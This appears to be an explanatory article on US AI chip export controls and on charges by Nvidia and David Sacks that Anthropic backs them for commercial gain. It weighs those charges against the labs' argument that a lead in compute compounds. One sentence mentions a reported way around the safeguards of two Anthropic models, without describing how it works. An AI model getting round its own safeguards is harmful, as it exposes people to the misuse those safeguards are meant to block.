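# Charges of Commercial Self-Interest Against AI Developers Who Advocate Chip Export Controls

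## Chip export controls and the companies they affect

Chip export controls are US rules that require a government licence to sell advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries, chiefly China. The United States introduced the controls in their present form in October 2022 and has since tightened, relaxed and again tightened them. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, urges the US government to make them stricter. Nvidia, the US company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has argued for years that American firms should be free to sell to China. Nvidia and some current and former Trump administration figures also accuse Anthropic and like-minded developers of backing the controls to weaken competitors, using national security as a pretext. Judging this self-interest charge requires some knowledge of what the chips do, what the rules forbid and how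 each company makes its money.

### What AI chips do

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. To process text, a computer multiplies and adds these numbers billions of times. Most of the multiplications can be done at the same time, and an AI chip does many thousands at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The computing power these chips supply is usually called compute.

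Training a model means setting its parameters. The developer runs text through the model and adjusts every parameter slightly, over and over, until the model predicts the text well. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations for each parameter and each token of text, a token being a word or part of one:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. One H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so it would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta ran up to 16,000 of them together, and that many can do the same work in about ten weeks. The chips must constantly exchange results during training, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

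Serving a model to customers places different demands on chips than training does. Generating each new token takes only about two operations per parameter, but the chip has to read the parameters from memory every time, so memory speed matters a lot. A single answer requires little computation, but a service with millions of users, or one whose models work for hours on a task, keeps large numbers of chips busy around the clock for as long as the developer offers it.

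Export controls have force because very few companies can supply the chips or the tools to make them. *Beyond Chips*, an analysis by the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute in Washington, takes its figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. In the last quarter of 2025, chips from US firms made up 96 percent of global AI computing capacity, with Nvidia at 67 percent, Google at 18 and Amazon at 11. China's Huawei held a small but growing share. The United States, Europe and Japan together account for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and the leading suppliers include ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

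### How a licence works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods that need a licence for export to some destinations. Whether an AI chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for small, densely packed chips.

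A company that wants to ship a listed chip to China applies to the bureau and names the product, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. The bureau consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. The rules also set a review policy for each kind of chip. An application will almost certainly fail under a "presumption of denial" but has a real chance under "case-by-case review". An administration can therefore change what China may buy by changing the review policy, without changing the list.

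The licence requirement still applies after a chip's first sale, whether the chip then goes to a buyer in another country or to a new owner in the same one. It also covers goods that never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made items that depend on US technology.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

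The Biden administration's rules of October 2022 required a licence to export to China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links that China could still buy, and in October 2023 the government changed the limits to cover them. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed but faster memory, which made it weak for training models though good for running them. The 2022 rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips, and the US has since worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales by their toolmakers.

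In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that would have sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had told Nvidia that the H20 chip now needed a licence, which halted sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged local companies from buying the H20.

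On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has more than six times the processing speed of the H20 and belongs to the Hopper generation, one behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still could not buy. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

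Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also requires import licences, which it decides on case by case. The first chips under that system reached the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia later stopped selling to China, although the US still allows the sales case by case. On 17 November, after a quarter with $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China, interim chief executive Colette Kress told analysts that the company's forecasts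 no longer included any, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported.

The same week, the government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting the advanced chips they could not buy, which they did by connecting to data centres in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) names one supplier of such computing power, Megaspeed of Singapore, which US authorities are also investigating over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

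Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, sets out the terms of the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. At 15,800 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H200s, few compared with the 16,000 chips that Meta used in 2024. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying customers that have a US parent. The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

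The administration was divided over the earlier policy. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although the Commerce Department is responsible for export controls. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, ABC News reported.

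### The three bills in Congress

All of these measures are regulations, which a president can loosen without asking Congress. Three bills would write stricter versions into law.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). In September, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) described the 18 months as a period for congressional review, so the provision's strictness will depend on the final text.

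The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, would oblige the Commerce Department to require a way to check that exported chips have not gone to a forbidden destination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the department up to a year and lets it choose among methods such as on-site audits and electronic location checks.

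The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. It would give US allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones, and would require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines in China.

All three bills passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee with support from both parties. In July 2026 their backers moved to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called this a new escalation in the rivalry between the United States and China. Attaching the bills improves their chances, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it does not guarantee that they will become law. In 2025 a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the package after Nvidia lobbied against it. On 3 December 2026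 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills. House and Senate leaders had already consented, and Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. As of 4 December negotiators had not released the final package, and none of the three bills was law.

### How the companies make their money

Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who may legally buy them, including cloud companies that rent them out, AI developers, governments and, when the rules permit, Chinese technology companies. Its sales depend little on which developer's model succeeds, as long as all the competing developers need compute.

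Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, are customers in that trade. They buy or rent compute to make models, then sell access to them. Their main products are closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service or a partner's. Customers pay by subscription or by the token to query the model remotely, while the parameters stay with the developer and its partners. OpenAI has also published some smaller models. Google both designs chips and sells access to its own closed models.

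Export controls can also apply to the developers' own products. American Action Forum notes that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their skill at cyberattacks and a reported way around their safeguards. The frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, also do not all take the same position on chips. Anthropic supports all three bills. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, asked Congress to drop them, and Curi reports that Anthropic is leaving the group over the dispute. An association's letter is weak evidence of what any one member wants, but it does mean that not every company that sells closed models shares Anthropic's position.

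The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a hospital with enough hardware could adapt it and run it on its own machines without paying DeepSeek or sending it any patient data. A developer that publishes a model loses some sales, because any cloud company can offer the same model at a lower price. But publishing can also attract users quickly, and Alibaba's cloud business rents computers to them. All three companies also sell access to their models, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest ones closed.

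Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, and it costs far less than reaching the same ability from scratch. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to produce most of a set of about 800,000 training examples, then trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on them, which made those models much better at mathematics. A company can also distill a competitor's closed model by posing as an ordinary customer and collecting the model's answers in bulk. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid their customers to build competing models through distillation.

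Regulatory capture here means that a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. For example, a city's taxi owners might persuade the council to cap the number of taxi permits by arguing that a cap would make the roads safer. The cap keeps out new competitors whether or not it improves safety. In the dispute over chips, critics accuse Anthropic of using export controls in the same way, to protect itself from Chinese developers of open-weight models.

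## The charge as Nvidia and administration figures make it

Two men have made most of the public accusations against Anthropic: Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive at the time, and David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI. In their statements and Nvidia's, the phrase "regulatory capture" covers at least three complaints. One is that chip export controls hold back Chinese developers whose cheap open-weight models take customers from closed ones. Another is that a licensing system for chips and models favors companies that are already big. A third is that Anthropic plays up the dangers of AI to get the rules it wants. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the others. The policy each statement addressed also matters, because some of the best-known statements were not about chips.

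### Holding back Chinese competitors

An early clash came in spring 2025 over the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May. On 30 April Anthropic published a briefing note that supported the rule and asked for tougher enforcement against smugglers, who it said had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Nvidia called these accounts "tall tales" and said that American companies would do better to innovate. Nvidia was wrong to dismiss the stories. Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters* reports that smugglers had used both methods to traffic electronics, though a few cases do not show how many AI chips get through.

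Nvidia's more serious accusation was that Anthropic wanted to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". On this view, Anthropic was seeking the government's help to win a contest it should win by making better products.

Sacks opposed chip export bills in Congress while serving in the White House. In September 2025 he urged senators to drop the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling abroad, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). The following January, Sacks, then the president's top adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, shared a post on X that attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act as a way to undermine the president, and added the single word "Correct" (Axios, 2026). *Washington Is Divided on AI Chip Exports*, a news story from that month, reports that the post also accused Anthropic's chief executive,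 Dario Amodei, of being one of the people secretly behind the bill. If Sacks meant to endorse that claim, this was one of the few times he tied Anthropic to a particular chip measure, but his one-word comment doesn't show how much of the post he was endorsing. Brian Mast, the Republican congressman who wrote the bill, responded that it was not his job to be a yes-man to Sacks or Huang.

Huang himself came closest to making the accusation in April 2026, in a sometimes heated interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had asked whether China should have the chips to build something like Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding security holes in software. Huang questioned why one layer of the AI industry should lose an entire market for the benefit of another. "Why are you so fixated on that AI model?" he asked. "That one company?" He later said that giving up the Chinese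 market was a disservice to the country, "all for the benefit of one company" (Patel, *Jensen Huang*). He did not name the company. He probably meant Anthropic, given what they had been discussing, but earlier in the interview he had called Anthropic's existence "great for the world" and said he was delighted to be an investor in it.

None of these statements explains how chip controls would make money for Anthropic, but the missing steps are easy to supply. Cheap Chinese open-weight models limit what Anthropic can charge for its own, and a developer that is short of chips will release weaker models, and release them later. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding. It also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios'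 *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Kimi K3 came out almost four years after the controls began, so if Anthropic wanted them to keep such models off the market, they had not worked.

### Licences for chips and models

The complaint about licensing is mainly Sacks's. On 14 October 2025, as White House AI czar, he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his next sentence, in which he held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was writing about state AI laws. The Decoder traces the dispute to California's SB 53, which imposes transparency requirements on AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company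 to support it publicly before it passed. SB 53 requires no licence to release a model and does not cover chip exports, so quoting the October post in an argument about chips changes the subject.

The charge expanded to include chips the following spring. On 1 March 2026 Sacks, still the czar, pointed out that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, reported that he was answering a video in which the investor Marc Andreessen accused the Biden administration of trying to centralise control of AI. By 27 March Sacks had given up the czar's title and become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. That day, on *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts, he said of Anthropic, "They do want a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models." He explained that companies would have to ask Washington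 before releasing a new model or selling AI chips anywhere in the world.

Sacks also allowed that Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America, which published the remarks. "Regardless, I do think it is a form of regulatory capture," he said, because such a regime "plays into the hands of the big companies" and protects them from newcomers. If the charge rests on the effect on competition, Anthropic cannot answer it by showing that it is sincere. But Sacks can then no longer call national security a pretext, because that would imply Anthropic is insincere.

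He had some grounds for linking chips with models. The Diffusion Rule, which Anthropic supported, covered the export of model parameters as well as chips. In June 2026, weeks after the podcast, Anthropic proposed letting the government block the release of frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue.

Model approvals and chip export licences affect startups differently, though. Suppose that testing a model for approval costs $5 million. A company with revenue of $65 billion a year, Anthropic's reported pace in August 2026, could easily afford that, while a startup with $10 million in the bank would spend half its money before it had a customer. This is how regulation usually favours incumbents, and it applies to model approvals unless the rules exempt small developers. A chip export licence falls on Nvidia and its foreign customers,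 and a startup in Texas needs no licence to buy chips for its own data centre. Export controls could still hurt that startup indirectly by leaving it with fewer Chinese open-weight models to build on, but that is again an argument about Chinese competition.

Sacks's later statements are about models. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. In a statement to Axios, while still co-chair of the advisory council, he warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". The "controls" here are approvals for models, although he listed a "pro-export" policy among the things the country should keep.

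In August Sacks nicknamed the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports his argument that a regulator would leave models waiting in line for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn, who refers to Sacks as the former czar, disagrees. He notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow plenty of rules, but concedes that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. His comparison works against the claim that regulation as such ends competition. It does not address the delay, which was a large part of what Sacks objected to, because restaurants do not have to wait for inspectors to test a new dish before serving it.

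Later that month, on *All-In*, Sacks made a sharper version of the argument. According to Shortform's (2026) summary, he predicted that governments would ban open models in the name of fairness, by holding them to safety standards that their design prevents them from meeting. A company that sells access to a closed model can cut off a dangerous user or repair a faulty safeguard, but a developer that has published a model's parameters can do neither. A rule that required every developer to keep those powers would therefore forbid open-weight models without mentioning them. So far, however, the administration's voluntary testing framework applied only to closed models, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported on 4 August.

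### Warnings as a lobbying tool

Sacks used the phrase "fear-mongering" in response to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. In the essay, Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks argues that such fear creates demand for regulation, and that the regulation protects Anthropic.

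Huang had made a similar point in June 2025, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, when he was asked about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang replied that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". Huang said Amodei also believed that Anthropic should be the only company building AI because it was too expensive for anyone else to build and so powerful that everyone would lose their jobs. Amodei denies ever having said anything of the kind. Export controls did not come up in the exchange.

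In January 2026, on the podcast *No Priors*, Huang said of companies that ask governments for more regulation that "their intentions are clearly deeply conflicted" and that they were "advocating for themselves", according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). He suggested that people who describe the end of the world to officials might want regulations that "suffocate startups". But when a host asked whether regulatory capture was the aim, Huang said he did not know, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*. He also granted that the pessimists said many sensible things. So neither of Anthropic's main accusers said that it acts from greed when given the chance. Huang's suspicion of companies that lobby would also have to apply to Nvidia, which asks for permission to sell chips in China.

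Amodei had likened selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. When Patel raised the comparison in the April interview, Huang called it "lunacy". He also said that people do the country a disservice when they frighten it into thinking of AI as a nuclear bomb. Huang was attacking the accuracy of the warnings, and he did not say there that Amodei had made the comparison for profit.

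### The reported proposals to ban open models

Trying to get open-weight models banned would be much stronger evidence that the labs want to be rid of competitors than any position on chips. Nvidia made an accusation along these lines in August 2025, after Amodei called for regulation on a podcast and dismissed the debate about open-source AI as a "red herring". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes Nvidia's response: "Lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation". The company added that such lobbying would make AI less safe and less democratic, but gave no example of it. Anthropic replied by restating its support for export controls, which Nvidia's quoted remarks had not mentioned.

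Sacks repeated the accusation on 19 July 2026, three days after the release of Kimi K3. He wrote that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". The next day, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) appeared to support the accusation. It cited a source close to the administration who said that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

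The report deserves some weight, since a person close to the administration could well know who had asked it for what. But it rests on one unnamed person, who named no lab. "Their allies" could include a think tank or an investor acting without a lab's knowledge, and Axios cites no document and gives no meeting date. The other measures in the article came from within the government. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations with which American companies need a licence to do certain business. It had also circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models, and the White House had considered making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped all of these plans, and Axios does not attribute any of the plans to a lab's request.

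PPC Land (2026) reports that within days, on 24 July, 77 organisations, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, published a letter defending open-weight models, and that Huang promoted it in his first post on X. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it denied ever having advocated a ban. OpenAI's signature does not fit well with Sacks's picture of two closed labs acting together, although signing a letter commits a company to little. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed labs stand to benefit if such models come under more scrutiny. Fortune (2026) observed that the defenders of open models, including Nvidia, also had money at stake.

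### The charge as a list of premises

Put together from all these statements, the self-interest charge over chips has six premises:

1. Anthropic has urged the US government to keep advanced chips from China. Documented.
2. Chinese open-weight models compete with Anthropic's closed models, often at a lower price. Documented.
3. The controls leave Chinese developers with less compute, and so with weaker models or a more expensive service. Partly documented: some leading Chinese AI companies have said that a shortage of compute is holding them back, but how much of the shortage the controls cause is an inference.
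4. Anthropic earns more with the controls than it would without them. Inferred.
5. Anthropic supports the controls because it expects this gain. Inferred.
6. National security is therefore a pretext. Inferred.

The accusers have the most trouble with the fifth premise. A company can profit from a policy it would support anyway, and most lobbying that people consider sincere also benefits the lobbyist. To show that profit is the reason, the accusers would need something like an internal memo, or a case in which Anthropic's commercial interest conflicted with its stated principles and it chose the commercial interest. Their statements contain neither. The nearest thing came in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that several people he trusted had told him of a remark by Amodei that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn reports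 that Anthropic denies it. Even if Amodei did say it, predicting that outcome is different from planning to bring it about through export controls.

Much less has to be true for the complaint about licensing to hold. Anthropic must favour approvals for models, which its June proposal shows it does, and approvals must cost small developers proportionally more, which is plausible but depends on the exemptions. The complaint about warnings requires the most, because it implies that Amodei and Clark say things about the danger of AI that they do not believe, or would not say without a financial motive.

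Nvidia also has a particular difficulty with the third premise. The charge depends on the controls holding Chinese developers back, but when Huang argues against the controls as policy, he says that they mostly do not. If he is right, they do little to protect Anthropic from Kimi or DeepSeek. Nvidia could reply that Anthropic mistakenly expects the controls to work, or that they hurt Chinese developers for a few years but help Chinese chipmakers for much longer. Either reply would make the two positions consistent, but it would also mean that Anthropic has less to gain from the controls.

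### Huang's case that the controls fail

Huang set out his policy objections to the controls at length in the April 2026 interview with Patel. Those objections do not depend on whether supporters of the controls are sincere.

Huang began by saying that China already makes 60 percent or more of the world's mainstream chips and has about half of its AI researchers. It also has abundant electricity and empty data centres with the power connected. AI work splits easily across many chips, he argued, so a developer with cheap power can make up for slow chips by using four or ten times as many. He said that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, had just had a record year and had shipped "millions" of them. Chinese factories make their AI chips on a 7-nanometre process (a smaller number means a newer generation of manufacturing). Huang put these chips roughly level with Nvidia's Hopper chips,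 on which, he said, developers had trained most of today's models. He added that Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount of computing, which China could already match.

He also argued that hardware matters less than people think. Transistors improve by about 25 percent a year, whereas a better algorithm can make a model ten times cheaper to run, and China has the researchers to find such algorithms. In Nvidia's own products, he said, transistors improved by about 75 percent between Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, while the whole system became fifty times better. The example also counts against his argument, because the United States withholds whole Blackwell systems from China, not just the transistors. But Huang's fifty-fold figure was for energy efficiency, which he said a country with plentiful power need not care about.

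Huang mainly argues that without Nvidia, Chinese developers will tune their models for Huawei's chips, and Huawei will use the sales to improve its products. Developers write software for the chips they have, and switching platforms is slow and expensive. Most of the world's AI developers now write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. China publishes more open models than any other country. If those models come to run best on Chinese hardware, he argues, customers in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia will have a reason to buy that hardware too. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. He had told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in spring 2025 that Huawei was already stepping in where Nvidia could not sell.

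Huang wanted American companies to get the newest chips first and to have the most of them, with Nvidia free to compete elsewhere, but he did not ask for unrestricted sales. He recommended talks between American and Chinese researchers about what nobody should use AI for, as a way to address the danger that China might use it in cyberattacks.

Patel's main objection was that no single amount of compute counts as enough. He cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Each additional chip would let a Chinese lab train a somewhat better model or run more copies of it, and a thousand automated hackers are less dangerous than a million. American labs had reached the abilities of Mythos first, and Anthropic had used the time to let other companies fix their software. When Patel pressed him on this, Huang answered, "And of course we're going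 to send them compute. So what?" That answer gave up the claim that sales would make no difference. It left Huang defending a trade-off in which the United States accepts somewhat stronger Chinese models now in return for keeping the world's developers on American chips.

Whether the trade is a good one depends partly on how firmly developers are tied to a platform. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, so switching is clearly possible. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work and that most customers want a model to run well out of the box. Earlier in the interview he had described Anthropic as "a unique instance, not a trend", which supports his point if few companies can do what Anthropic did. But the Chinese customers who matter most in this argument are large, skilled labs that are more like Anthropic than like an ordinary buyer.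 They could presumably leave Nvidia as soon as Huawei's chips were good enough.

Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, also objects that if a developer could do just as well with many cheap, older chips, nobody would pay Nvidia's prices and China would not need Nvidia. Smith notes that Huang described Chinese researchers as "limited in compute" when he praised their clever algorithms. Huang has a partial answer, which is that customers prefer Nvidia's chips because they are easier to program. That explains some of the price, but he also told Patel, without qualification, that Nvidia's chips were better than the Chinese ones.

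Smith also separates two policies that people tend to discuss as one, withholding chipmaking machines from China and withholding chips. Few people in Washington dispute the policy on machines, and the quarrel with Huang is entirely about the chips. Yet Huang's forecast depends heavily on the machines. Patel expected Chinese factories to remain at 7 nanometres while Nvidia moved to 1.6, in which case Huawei would struggle to win customers abroad, whatever software they were used to. Huang was sure that the factories would advance. If they do, keeping Nvidia out of China will have given Huawei a protected home market in which to catch up.

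## The argument the labs give: a compute lead that compounds

Anthropic argues that a lead in compute compounds, an argument its accusers call a pretext. By its reasoning, a developer with more compute trains better models and gets through its research faster. As AI takes over more of that research, the developer with more chips speeds up further, and a small lead grows into a lasting one. If this is right, a chip sale to China damages the American position more than a sale of the same size in an ordinary industry would, because the effect keeps growing after delivery.

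Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gave an early version of this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 and returned to it a year later in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The fullest version is *2028*, an Anthropic policy paper from May 2026 that describes two possible outcomes of the competition with China.

The idea also appears outside Anthropic. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) said that American companies want AI that can "improve itself recursively, resulting in runaway advantages". Lohn said Chinese companies are instead trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for many jobs.

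### More chips, better models

Amodei wrote the 2025 essay in the week after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had come close to American models at a much lower reported cost, and many people concluded that chips mattered less than they had thought. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. His argument began with scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers put more computation into training them. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. Each step costs ten times as much as the last, so a developer with a tenth of the money is one step behind.

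Better methods lower these costs. Amodei calls such an improvement a "compute multiplier", and says that every frontier lab regularly finds small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes one of 2x, and very occasionally one of 10x. He guessed that their combined effect was about 4x a year. According to Amodei, companies spend the savings on smarter models rather than buying fewer chips, because a smarter model is worth so much. If two developers both learn a trick that doubles the value of their chips, the one with ten times as many chips keeps its tenfold advantage.

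He then argued that DeepSeek had done nothing unusual. Its V3 model, the basis for R1, performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold in a year, and V3 was also worse than those models by about a factor of two, it should cost about an eighth as much to train. DeepSeek was not short of chips either. According to news reports, it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which Amodei guessed was a half to a third of what the major American labs had. He admitted he could not be sure the reports were true. If they were, the controls had not yet opened much of a gap by early 2025, and his case for the controls depended on his forecast that the gap would grow much larger with the next generation of chips.

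### More chips, faster research

Scaling laws alone give the developer with more chips a steady advantage, but the labs argue that research makes that advantage grow. To learn whether a new method helps, a lab typically trains small models with and without it and compares the results. Most ideas fail, and a lab with more compute can try more of them at once or test them on larger models, where the results are more reliable. Amodei noted that both DeepSeek and the American labs had many more chips than they needed to train their best-known models, and used the rest for research.

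Anthropic's 2026 paper uses this point to answer people who expect a chip shortage to make Chinese engineers more inventive. It argues that better algorithms are "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Huang had told Patel that China's researchers could find the algorithms to make up for its chips. Anthropic agrees that the researchers are excellent but thinks they won't be able to run enough experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, also calls a shortage of compute a huge handicap in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By its count, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

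In the next step of the argument, AI starts to do the research that improves AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that this feedback loop was "gathering steam month by month". He thought one generation of AI might be able to build the next without human help in only one or two years. In the same essay, quoted by Quartz, he wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party.

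Automated research would make chips more important. A lab can hire only so many good researchers, however many chips it owns. Once AI models can do the work, the lab can add researchers by running more copies, and the number of copies depends on its chips. China's large supply of talented engineers would then count for less. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, makes a similar argument in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The paper suggests that an advantage in the chips used to run models, as opposed to training them, could be the key to a larger lead if AI increasingly speeds up AI research.

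In 2025 Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, it would have such systems too; otherwise only the United States and its allies would, at least for a time. He said it was unclear whether that situation would last, but saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become durable, since AI can help to make smarter AI. By May 2026 Anthropic was making the claim without that caution. It wrote that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage", and that better algorithms then give the country that has them a lasting lead.

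In between, in April 2026, Anthropic had given selected partners a model called Mythos Preview. Anthropic presents it as the start of a period of acceleration and reports that, with the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That is a striking jump in what a model can do, but it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which is what the argument depends on.

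### The 2028 paper and its figures

Anthropic published the paper on 14 May, during President Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip controls, as The Decoder pointed out. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy, military and domestic surveillance. Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly.

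The paper recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, and support for American AI exports. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, Chinese AI companies compete for foreign customers only in a handful of authoritarian countries. Anthropic presents this as a gain for democracies, but it would also benefit Anthropic, and it closely resembles what Nvidia and Sacks accuse the company of wanting.

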